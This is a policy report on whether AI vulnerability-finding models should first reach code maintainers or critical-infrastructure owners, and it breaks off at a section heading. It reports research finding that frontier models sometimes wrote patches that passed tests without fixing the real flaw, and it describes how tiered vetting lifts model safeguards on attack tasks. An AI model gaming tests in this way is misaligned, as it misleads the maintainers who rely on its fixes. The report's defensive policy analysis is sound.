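# Early defensive AI for critical software: should it go to the people who maintain the code or to the organisations that own it?

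## Who owns, runs and maintains critical software

Critical software is software whose failure would stop something many people rely on, such as card payments, hospital records, the electricity grid or the telephone network. Like all software, it contains mistakes, and some of them are vulnerabilities, which attackers can use to break in, steal data or shut a system down. Finding vulnerabilities used to require people with rare skills, but AI models now do much of that work. The companies that build the strongest models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, give chosen defenders earlier or greater access to the models, or to what they find, than the public gets. This practice is called early access, and it requires the companies to decide which defenders get access first.

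Other people wrote most of the code in a bank's or power company's systems, and the company often has no means of changing it. That weakens the case for giving the company defensive AI early, even though it has the most to lose.

### Four roles

This report distinguishes four roles that people often conflate in everyday speech. The **owner** is the organisation that holds the rights to a system or is responsible for it, whether or not it can change the code. The **operator** runs the system day to day, keeping the servers up and installing updates. A **vendor** sells or supplies a product, usually one built partly from other people's components. The **maintainer** is the person or team both able and authorised to change a piece of code and publish a new version. A good engineer at a bank who can repair a shared library is not its maintainer if they lack the authority to release the repair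 to its other users.

In the simplest case one organisation is both owner and maintainer. Microsoft holds the rights to Windows, employs the engineers who write it, and sends updates straight to its users' machines. In slides on the year's flood of AI-found flaws, Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, listed a near-record 167 flaws that Microsoft fixed in spring 2026. Anyone who tells Microsoft about a flaw in its own Windows code has told the people who can repair it. (Even Windows contains code from elsewhere, including a copy of curl, the open-source tool whose development Stenberg leads.)

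Owner and maintainer part company in three common situations.

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy and change under a public licence. Stenberg depicts a modern program as a layer of custom code on top of a stack of ready-made components. The Atlantic Council doubts that anyone could name software in daily use that does not rely on open source. Volunteers run many of these projects. Companies that depend on the projects usually have no contract with the volunteers and cannot order them to fix a flaw. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, and Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a Java logging library, each exposed a huge number of organisations that had never dealt with the maintainers.

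**Outsourced systems.** A government department or a bank may pay a contractor to build and run a system. The owner is responsible for the system, but the contractor's staff know the code, and the contract determines who may work on it and what that work costs. If the contractor leaves, the owner can be left with the rights to the system but no employees who understand it.

A hospital's infusion pump or a factory's controller comes with its software already installed. The hospital owns the pump but normally has neither the source code nor permission to alter it. The manufacturer may have bought part of that software from a chip supplier, which took some of it from an open-source project.

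### The path of a fix

curl moves data across networks, and its library form, libcurl, sits inside a great many other programs. Stenberg puts the number of installations at "many billion". Suppose that one copy is in a bank's payment system, that a software company sold the bank that system, and that an outsourcing contractor runs it on Linux servers. A researcher finds a flaw in libcurl that lets a hostile server take over any program connecting to it.

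The report goes first to the curl project, which is upstream, where people write the component's code. Everyone who builds curl into something else is downstream. The maintainers first triage the report, checking whether the flaw is real, whether someone has already reported it, and whether it is a security problem or an ordinary bug. Stenberg says this takes hours to days per report, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. The maintainers then publish a new version and a CVE, the public identifier for the flaw.

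Nothing has changed at the bank yet. Linux servers mostly get their software from a distribution, such as Debian or Red Hat Enterprise Linux, whose packagers gather thousands of separately written components and make them work together. Their users want stability, so the packagers often keep an old version of curl for years and backport new fixes, adapting them to the older code. Projects that maintain several versions of their own software must also backport fixes, and they sometimes miss one. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses fixes that are on a project's main branch, where developers work on the newest code, but not in any version that users can install.

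The payment product may not use the distribution's curl. Vendors often bundle their own copy of a library so that the product behaves the same on every machine, and the distribution's update doesn't change that copy. In that case the vendor has to notice that its product contains curl, work out whether an attacker could reach the flaw, then rebuild the product, test it and release it. A software bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of components, should help with the first step.

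The contractor installs that release, but will first want to try it on a test system and wait for an agreed maintenance window. If the contract does not cover unscheduled work, somebody has to negotiate. Finally, the bank's managers approve the change and accept the risk that it interrupts payments. The curl licence would have let the bank repair its own copy on the first day, but that is little help when the copy is inside a product whose source code the bank does not have.

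Tim Willis, the head of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used products, calls part of this delay the "upstream patch gap". It is the time between an upstream fix becoming available and downstream companies shipping it, CyberScoop reported.

### Coordinated disclosure and the 90-day window

Publishing a fix also tells attackers where to look, because they can compare the old code with the new. Researchers therefore usually practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maintainer privately and publish the flaw after an agreed time. The deadline stops vendors from leaving a report unaddressed indefinitely. Ninety days became the custom. In an early update on its vulnerability work, Anthropic described the convention as 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days from the release of a patch if that comes sooner. From 2021, Project Zero followed a "90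 + 30" rule, which gave vendors 90 days to write a fix and users 30 more to install it.

The time between reporting a flaw and publishing it is getting shorter. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, with few exceptions, then after 60 days from February 2027 and after 30 days from January 2028. The policy no longer allows an extra month for installing fixes. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set limits of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027.

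Both organisations' main reason is that if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so keeping quiet gives less time to fix it than it used to. They differ over whether to withhold details after a patch. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, and that withholding the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that downstream users can catch up. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also provides for a 14-day extension if a maintainer is making progress, and for referral to an outside coordinator if a maintainer has not replied within 15 days.

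Project Zero's rule is harder for the bank, because from 2028 the same 30 days will have to cover work by the curl team, the packager, the vendor and the contractor, as well as the bank's own approval.

### What AI has changed

The most widely quoted measure of the change is *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a test built from 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects. In its main version, the testers give an AI agent the unrepaired code and a short description of a flaw, and the agent must write an input that triggers it. The attempt succeeds if the input crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one. The best agents in that paper succeeded about 20% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models went from finding under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

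CyberGym's descriptions tell the agent roughly where each flaw lies and what kind it is, so the agent doesn't have to find it unaided. All the flaws are memory errors in C or C++ programs, which leaves out many of the software problems a bank faces. Some successes are also accidental, because the crash comes from a different flaw from the intended one. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) checked the crashes in one complete run by the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Counting only those caused by the intended flaw lowered its score from 85.3% to 78.8%, still more than three times the best result in the original CyberGym paper.

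Evidence from outside the benchmark supports the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues ran their agents on 431 open-source projects without any descriptions, the agents found 25 previously unknown flaws. By October 2026, Anthropic had collected over 29,000 candidate flaws in six months of scanning, and its staff had been able to check about 6,000 of them.

Attackers can get models that score nearly as high on this test as the restricted ones. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares the developers' own figures for two restricted models with its own runs of models that anyone can download. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber scored 85.6% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 83.1%, while the downloadable Kimi K3 scored 82.9% and GLM-5.3 80.6%. Any lead that early access gives defenders looks short.

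### What early access means in December 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market and offered it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anyone can now buy Claude Fable 5.2, which, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help with risky work, including some kinds of hacking. Mythos 5.2 goes to vetted organisations, and security teams apply for it through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which is also open to open-source maintainers. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* reported in November that initial users of OpenAI's model also need approval, under a scheme called Daybreak Red.

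Early access is now mostly about permission and less about getting a model months before everyone else. The policy idea behind it is differential access, which means shaping who gets AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers.

### A model, a scan or a fix

Offers of "access" cover three quite different things, and a defender who can use one may have no use for another.

A defender given only the model has to run it on the code, sort the output, and write and test the repairs. That suits an organisation with security engineers to spare.

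With **a scan**, somebody else runs the model and sends the defender a list of suspected flaws. Anthropic's OSS Scanner does this free for open-source projects that sign up. No human checks the reports before they go out, but they explain how to reproduce each flaw and sometimes suggest a repair. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, describes an early trial in which professional testers examined 97 serious findings from 48 projects. Only one was invalid, and 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings. The quality is high, but somebody on the project still has to read every report. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified serious reports, which rules out many of the projects in most trouble.

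Permission to scan code can also depend on who owns or maintains it. Early terms for Claude Code Security, a scanning product for companies, let customers scan code they owned, or open-source projects they maintained or actively contributed to. Anthropic excluded code "owned by or licensed from third parties". Under those terms, the bank could have scanned the programs it wrote itself, but not the payment product.

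**A finished fix** is a change to the code that a maintainer can review, accept and publish. Stenberg complains that AI reports are easy to generate and hard to process, and that they "rarely contain fixes". Wolf and Cochran (2026) make the same complaint in the title of *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, which describes a pilot where GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026) describes Patch the Planet, a programme with a similar aim.

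But Stenberg also says that writing the repair is usually the quick part. If he is right, attaching a patch to an unchecked report saves a maintainer little work, and most of the value comes from someone checking the report first. Even a perfect patch is only a proposal until someone with the authority to publish it does so.

### Three views of who should come first

One view is that large vendors and infrastructure owners should come first, because their systems have the most users and the most serious consequences if they fail, they have the staff to use a powerful model, and a company such as Microsoft can fix its own code and deliver the update itself. A second view is that maintainers should come first, because only they can change the shared components, and one fix to curl can help everyone downstream. A third view is that maintainers already have more reports than they can handle,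 so the help should go to intermediaries (foundations, security firms and the AI companies' own engineers) who check the findings, write the fixes and see them through on the maintainers' behalf.

Much of the disagreement is over facts. The case for giving the AI directly to maintainers assumes that dependency maps, which show which software relies on which components, are good enough to identify the critical code and someone able and trusted to change it. Outsourced and legacy systems may have no such person outside the contractor, and possibly none inside it. The case for repairing code upstream also assumes that repairs will get through packagers, vendors and contractors to the machines that need them. If the main shortage is of people to check and repair code, wider access to the strongest models will help little until somebody pays for those people.

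## The case for starting with large vendors and infrastructure owners

People who favour serving large organisations first are thinking of cases like Microsoft. More than 1.4 billion active devices run its software, so one repair to its own Windows code can protect a huge number of people.

Supporters of this approach also think large organisations are safer to trust. A model that finds flaws for defenders will find them for attackers too, so every new user adds an account that someone could steal or misuse. A company with a security team and monitored logins is easier to vet than a stranger.

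### Grading defenders

The policy researchers Ee and Kraprayoon turned this reasoning into a procedure. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), they look back on their May 2025 report, which coined the term "differential access" and advised AI companies on which defenders to help.

Under the 2025 procedure, a company first rates its model's cyber skills from 0 to 6. Level 3 roughly matches a professional with several years' experience, and level 6 matches a well-funded state. The highest score in any one skill points to one of three approaches. Companies should promote access to weaker models as widely as possible. They should manage access to stronger ones, giving vetted defenders more than the public. For the most dangerous models, they should deny access by default, admitting only a handful of users or running the model on their behalf. Ee and Kraprayoon want some defenders to benefit even from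 these models, because a hostile state might build or steal a similar one while everyone else went without.

The company then grades the defenders on criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much other people depend on an organisation, judged by factors such as its market share and place in the supply chain. Maturity is whether the organisation can keep its access safe and has staff who can use the model. The company also sets a minimum standard, which includes a clean record, some way of supervising how staff use the model, and a history of handling security incidents.

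The two grades produce three types of defender. Keystone defenders, such as Apple, Microsoft, Linux, the big cloud providers and security vendors like CrowdStrike, score high on both. They come first partly because an attack on one spreads to its customers. When attackers hid malicious code in an ordinary update from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, the compromise reached some 18,000 organisations.

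Low-maturity critical actors matter just as much but cannot easily use the tools. Most energy companies are in this group. Their control systems may be decades old and cut off from outside networks, safety rules make every change slow, and few of their staff know AI. For this group, the 2025 report advised AI companies to work with the equipment makers, installers and security firms that serve the operators, rather than with the operators themselves. So even in this version of the view, owning critical infrastructure is not enough reason to receive the model directly.

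Force multipliers are independent researchers, bug hunters and universities. They are capable but not critical themselves, so they come second for access and would be among the first to lose it if a model became much more dangerous.

A volunteer whose library is inside thousands of products does highly critical work, but one person is unlikely to have audit reports, an incident team or a policy on AI use, and so could easily fall below the minimum requirements.

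The 2025 report also concedes that keystone defenders have strong reasons to buy these tools anyway, which weakens this view. But it argues that they buy too slowly, so attackers with a strong model could find an unknown flaw in a major operating system and build a self-spreading attack around it before the vendor had finished adopting the same technology. It compares this scenario to NotPetya and WannaCry, two attacks that caused billions of dollars of damage. The argument is plausible, but it justifies a head start of some months, not permanent privileged access.

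### How Anthropic chose its partners

The 2025 report proposed a "rapid response force of keystone defenders", a small group that would use a new model to test and repair its own software before attackers had anything similar. Ee and Kraprayoon had suggested Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. All three were in Project Glasswing when it began on 7 April 2026.

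Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the other outside launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic invited them to scan open-source systems as well as their own. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, which suggests it thought defenders mainly lacked access to the model.

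On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the first group had few members from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Every new member had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

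That estimate is close to the 2025 report's idea of criticality. It measures how many people would suffer if a partner's code failed, but not whether the partner can repair the flaws it finds. Anthropic did give some weight to the ability to make repairs, since many of the June entrants were companies or non-profits that maintain code others rely on. A water company could still qualify under the estimate while running almost no software it wrote itself.

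Anthropic was in a hurry because it expected many other AI companies to have models as strong as Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools, and Glasswing determined which of them got access first.

### What the partners found and fixed

Anthropic reported on 22 May that the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, and that several were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its engineers considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

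While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the newer model may not explain the whole increase. The result is still impressive because Mozilla also fixed all 271 flaws. However, Firefox is open source and Mozilla's staff maintain it, so the example could also be used to argue for starting with maintainers.

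The clearest evidence on speed comes from Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and proposes repairs. Customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributed this pace largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually wait for volunteers working through coordinated disclosure. The difference has persisted, with VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counting only 217 of Anthropic's reported findings as fixed by November.

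This is good evidence for giving AI tools to organisations that control their own code, but weak evidence for giving them early access to a restricted model, because the Claude Security customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. The 2,100 figure also doesn't show how many flaws the same companies found and left alone.

The totals have since grown much larger. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) put the partners' count at 129,000 or more verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic said that only some partners had answered its survey and that it expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, in a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Of those flaws and another 5,500 from Anthropic's own open-source scanning, more than 33,000 had so far been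 rated high or critical.

However, verified flaws still have to be repaired. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### Partners who maintain their code and partners who depend on others

The published totals combine organisations that can do very different things with a finding.

Cloudflare is in the best position because it writes much of the software behind its service and runs the service itself. When it fixes one of its own programs, customers are protected without installing anything. The fix skips almost all of the long chain of packager, vendor and contractor in the earlier example of the bank's payment system.

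Palo Alto Networks, Oracle and Microsoft also maintain their products, but much of what they sell runs on customers' machines. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Only the company could have made those patches, but its customers have to install them, and many will want to test them first.

JPMorganChase can repair the programs its own staff wrote, but much of its other software comes from elsewhere. Quincy Castro is head of security at Chainguard, a company that rebuilds open-source packages and distributes hardened versions. He told Infosecurity Magazine that JPMorganChase and another American bank, BNY, had used frontier AI models to find flaws in open-source packages. The banks said they were not equipped to fix the flaws, given the scale and complexity of the work.

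Chainguard sells the kind of help the banks wanted, so Castro has an interest in describing the problem this way, but the account is plausible. JPMorganChase was among the first dozen organisations in Glasswing and had far more money than any volunteer project. Early access still left it with a list of faults in other people's code, and a regional hospital would be worse off.

When many owners scan the same packages, they also create work for the maintainers. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called one of the project's security lists "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers running the same AI tools kept sending it duplicate reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

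People who favour owners reasonably reply that an owner who knows about a flaw can often reduce the danger before a repair exists, for example by blocking the traffic an attacker would need to send or taking the vulnerable service offline. They also point out that owners have money. The banks' request led Chainguard and its partners to set up a shared repair effort called Athena. Banks also backed Lightwell, a project by IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. Customers of Lightwell's premium service are expected to bring a strong cyber model and their own reports of flaws for Red Hat to fix. On this account, the banks were useful as searchers and paying customers, even though they could not do the repairs.

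I would not apply that argument to every owner. It holds for a bank that can pay several suppliers and staff a security team, but most water utilities cannot do either.

### Who does the choosing

Glasswing's first members were mostly large American firms. Ee and Kraprayoon, whose own proposal Glasswing resembled, criticised this because important digital infrastructure exists all over the world. The June expansion partly addressed their criticism. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

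Widening the membership does not settle who should decide. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios also observed that selective access lets the AI companies restrict dangerous tools while making money from them. Large firms are better placed to lobby than small ones, whatever the written criteria. Governments can also intervene, as when a US export-control directive suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

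Anthropic has since replaced much of this private selection with an application process. On 6 October it merged Glasswing with an existing scheme for security professionals. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three levels of access to the company's strongest models. The comparison below follows the rules in Anthropic's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*.

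| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Breaking into systems with the owner's permission, writing attack code | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers | Organisations | Organisations, each reviewed with the US government |
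| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The access levels differ a great deal in practice. The Hacker News reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of 50 cyber tasks. Without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they still blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards.

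Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access and do not have to seek approval again for current models. For new applicants, according to Anthropic's guide, running critical infrastructure is not enough by itself to qualify for Specialized Access, and Defense Access suits most infrastructure operators. The programme's criteria have therefore shifted from how much damage an attack would do towards what work the applicant's staff will perform. That seems a better test to me, although early members keep access that a similar organisation would now have to qualify for.

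American influence over the top level remains strong. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, from October, also listed reasons for refusing applicants, including an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. These are sensible precautions against misuse, but they could exclude a capable defender because of its location.

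Approval under the program covers security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent research on flaws. A contractor needs separate approval to use the program's models on a customer's system, and under a managed service the customer never prompts the model. The contractor running the bank's payment system in the earlier example would therefore have to apply twice.

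Many owners do not need the program. Anthropic lets anyone use its generally available models to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. Since August, Claude Enterprise customers have also been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Vetting mainly allows riskier work, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable or attacking a live system to test it. A company that only wants to find and fix flaws in its own code no longer has to wait to be vetted.

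### Sorting by reach, consequence and shared dependencies

In their June 2026 essay, Ee and Kraprayoon support restricted access because it gives defenders time, and then ask how defenders should use it. They compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which helps only if somebody is making and distributing vaccines. They estimated that downloadable models were about eight months behind the best models. The gap on CyberGym has since become very small.

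They suggest several ways of deciding whom to help first. Sorting by reach favours cloud providers and firms that run security for many clients, because improving one provider's tools helps all its customers. Sorting by consequence favours energy, water, transport and communications, along with parts of the defence industry. Here they would also ask how long a service takes to recover, since a well-protected power grid might be back within hours but a damaged water plant could take days.

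Choosing organisations by their reach and choosing them by their need for help can give opposite answers. A cloud provider has enormous reach and probably has good engineers already, while a town's water company has little reach and may have no security staff.

Ee and Kraprayoon would also look for shared dependencies, the software and hardware that many sectors rely on at once. One of their examples is LiteLLM, an open-source package for AI applications into which attackers slipped code that stole login details. For dependencies of that kind, the people to help are the maintainers. Another example is the equipment that connects an organisation's network to the internet. The security firm Mandiant reported that the four most commonly exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in such devices. Their code is usually proprietary, so only the manufacturer can repair it, and everyone else has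 to wait if the manufacturer is slow. The case for vendors is strongest for closed products like these, because the vendor is also the maintainer.

The case for infrastructure operators is different because it depends less on finding flaws in code. The 2025 report examined five well-known attacks on infrastructure, including the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline. Three exploited no major software vulnerability, and the other two owed more to bad configuration than to flaws in code. The Colonial attackers got in through remote access that lacked a second login check. Five selected cases cannot establish how common this is, but operators can correct their own settings without a maintainer's help, which is a good reason to give them AI early. They may most need tools that list every device on the network and detect unusual traffic. A model that produces thousands of reports about a supplier's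 code would be much less useful to them.

Ee and Kraprayoon call hospitals, utilities and ports "trailing-edge organizations" and argue that access to a model alone will not do much for them. Someone has to turn the model into a tool that works alongside old equipment, test it safely and help staff to use it. They point to UPGRADE, a US government programme spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching flaws in hospitals. One team in the programme is building a simulated hospital for testing. They also want public money to place engineers in organisations that cannot hire their own.

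Anthropic has started something similar. Sabin (2026) reported on 8 October, in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, that the company would send models, engineers and threat research to companies that already protect utilities and other operators. The founding partners include Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial control equipment, and consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte. Rockwell can change the code in its own products, while consultancies can generally install updates and correct settings for their clients but not change the code. Sabin noted that Anthropic had not said who would pay for the computing, and that it was unclear how the partners would test and install repairs without interrupting the utilities' service.

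## The case for starting with maintainers

JPMorganChase and BNY found flaws in open-source packages and then had to look for someone else to fix them. People who favour starting with maintainers would have given the AI to the packages' own developers. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, argued for this in *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026), published the day the project began. He pointed out that hospitals, banks and telephone companies depend on open-source code, yet the best security tools had been a luxury for organisations with large budgets and dedicated teams. He wanted maintainers to get the new tools free because many could not otherwise afford them.

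Zemlin had an interest in saying so, because the Linux Foundation was a Glasswing partner and received part of Anthropic's donations. Maintainers have since added more reasoning and some evidence.

### One repair for everyone downstream

If the bank in the earlier example had access to the source code of its payment product, its engineers could repair the flawed copy of libcurl inside it. That would protect one bank, and the engineers would have to repeat the repair whenever the vendor sent a new version that still contained the flaw. If the curl team makes the repair, every distribution, vendor and developer that takes the next release of curl gets it.

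The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites Heartbleed and Log4Shell as examples of how one defect in a widely reused component can spread to the software built on it. A repair spreads more slowly, because each vendor has to release its own update. But if a thousand vendors bundle a library, one upstream repair means that none of them has to write its own.

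The saving is large, but it shows only that flaws should be fixed upstream. A bank could use the model to find a flaw in curl and report it to the maintainers, and everyone downstream would benefit just as much. Supporters of starting with maintainers also need to show that outsiders would use the AI less effectively.

### Judging whether a finding matters

A project's threat model defines what the program should protect and whom it trusts, but its maintainers may never have written it down. For example, a database may deliberately let its administrator run any command on the server. A scanner without the threat model could report this feature as a serious flaw, and an outside engineer might agree.

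The Apache Software Foundation tested how useful this knowledge is. It hosts many open-source projects, each run by its own management committee, and had access to Mythos 5 through Glasswing. According to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, the security team first invited committees to write down their threat models: which components matter, what the software trusts by design, what it leaves to the operator and what is out of scope. Seventy-five committees, covering more than 180 repositories, took part. The security team checked each document against the code, then ran Mythos 5 on 230 repositories over three days in August 2026.

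Scans that used a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because the AI spent less effort rediscovering decisions that the project had already made. The committees also received fewer irrelevant findings. The foundation reported few false alarms but gave no counts, so the modest cost saving is the only firm measure of the benefit. Once maintainers have written a threat model, they can publish it so that a bank's scanner can use it too.

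Maintainers' judgement still matters after the scan. The foundation ranks findings by how soon a maintainer should deal with them, given how people deploy the software. A flaw labelled high severity may be in code that nobody reaches, in which case a volunteer need not rush to fix it.

Writing the repair takes similar knowledge. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. Both models had the looser safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic allow vetted defenders. The researchers varied the accuracy of the instructions and the method, from a single attempt to repeated attempts with a checking tool. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without otherwise changing the program's behaviour.

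Both models had low success rates. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests but didn't fix the underlying mistake. Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that engineers who know the codebase have to supervise the models. The researchers chose hard flaws and sometimes gave the models wrong information, so results on everyday bugs are probably better. Both companies have since released stronger models. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer who had been sceptical, told Zemlin that some AI patches were "pretty good".

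An outside owner will struggle to tell a good patch from a bad one. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an AI report to curl that had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned of. This example weakens Zemlin's hope that AI will dramatically reduce the burden on maintainers, because someone who knows the code still has to read each patch.

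### Many searchers and one inbox

If fifty banks use similar models to scan the same library, they will find many of the same flaws, and the library's maintainers may receive fifty reports. Stenberg wrote that he did not regret the large batch of findings curl had asked for, partly because other people have capable models too and would probably have reported the same problems one by one. The Apache Software Foundation likewise expected AI-generated reports to arrive whatever it did, so it preferred to run the scans itself, on terms that the projects had set.

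Even a single searcher produces duplicates. By November 2026, VulnCheck had counted about 1,654 of them among Anthropic's 37,966 reported findings, or 4.4%. This figure doesn't measure how often separate owners report the same flaw. The best evidence for that is still Torvalds' complaint about the Linux security list.

A scan by the maintainers prevents duplicate reports only if they also repair the flaws, or publish a list of known problems, before other people start searching. If they do neither, each bank that scans the code will still find and report the same flaws. Early access gives maintainers a head start on this work, which helps only those who have time to do it.

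### How OSS Scanner works

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched on 8 October 2026, is the most direct attempt to put maintainers first. The idea comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that has tested important open-source programs since 2016 by feeding them huge numbers of unusual inputs. OSS Scanner uses language models to read and test the code.

Core maintainers apply by proposing an addition to a public list on GitHub. Anthropic checks by hand that each applicant is a core maintainer and decides case by case. Its main criteria, borrowed from OSS-Fuzz, are that the project should be established and should matter to infrastructure or to users' security. Projects have a stronger claim if they handle data from strangers over a network, or if they have many users or dependent projects.

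Anthropic also considers a project's age, how often its developers update it, its licence, its popularity on GitHub, its usage statistics and which sectors rely on it. It also looks at the project's criticality score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates its importance. No single factor is decisive, and applicants can add a sentence explaining why their project is important. New projects typically do not qualify, nor do most forks (separately developed copies of an existing project).

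The maintainers supply a contact address and a build file that installs everything the project needs and compiles it on Anthropic's machines. The scan itself runs without internet access. Maintainers can also say which inputs an attacker could control, how they rate severity and what kind of patches they want. This gives OSS Scanner a simple version of Apache's threat models.

The results come by email as a bundle of reports. Each report explains the flaw, includes a reproducer (an input or script that triggers it) and any suggested patch, and where possible identifies the change that introduced the flaw. curl's first bundle, on 5 November, contained 45 suspected vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Later scans look for new flaws and ones that earlier scans missed, and their frequency depends on demand and how widely people use the project.

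AI agents cross-check OSS Scanner's findings in place of human reviewers. Anthropic's normal disclosure process uses human reviewers, who by October had checked only about a fifth of the candidate flaws. Some maintainers had already asked for unreviewed reports and received nearly 5,000. OSS Scanner's findings have no publication deadline, but if Anthropic later confirms one by hand, it may start the usual 90-day disclosure period when it tells the maintainer.

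### What the validation test measured

In the early trial, the professionals who normally check Anthropic's reports to maintainers tested 97 scanner findings from 48 projects. Pogorelec reported that 85 met the standard for an ordinary disclosure. If the 11 duplicates also count as real flaws, 96 of the 97 findings were correct.

The German site KIberblick pointed out some limits of the test in *OSS Scanner: Anthropic verschiebt die Triage* (2026). The testers worked on Anthropic's behalf, saw output from an early version of the scanner, and examined only findings that the scanner had rated high or critical. The last limit seems the most important. The sample averaged about two findings per project, whereas curl received 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once, 44 of which Anthropic itself had rated low. The test is good evidence that serious findings are usually real, but maintainers may spend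 most of their time on the minor ones.

Todd Ouska, of the encryption library wolfSSL, said that all but two of the 74 reports his project received were valid, and that five became CVEs. By that count, 97% of the reports described real mistakes, and about 7% described flaws that needed a public identifier. Maintainers generally want to know about ordinary bugs too, but a small team might prefer to receive only the five that became CVEs.

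Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports, including the raw ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He said an engineer can confirm a flaw immediately when the report includes a working exploit. Stenberg credited the scanner with finding one of the worst curl flaws of recent years. Anthropic has admitted that the reports can exaggerate severity or be wrong about a project's security assumptions, mistakes that a maintainer is best placed to catch.

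Under the terms of service, the project bears the risk of such mistakes. Maintainers must check every report and patch themselves, and Anthropic limits its total liability to $1,000. KIberblick objects that volunteers end up doing quality control on a model that produces more output than its own developer can keep up with. The objection has some force, but the scheme is voluntary and a project can leave at any time.

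### Giving maintainers the model

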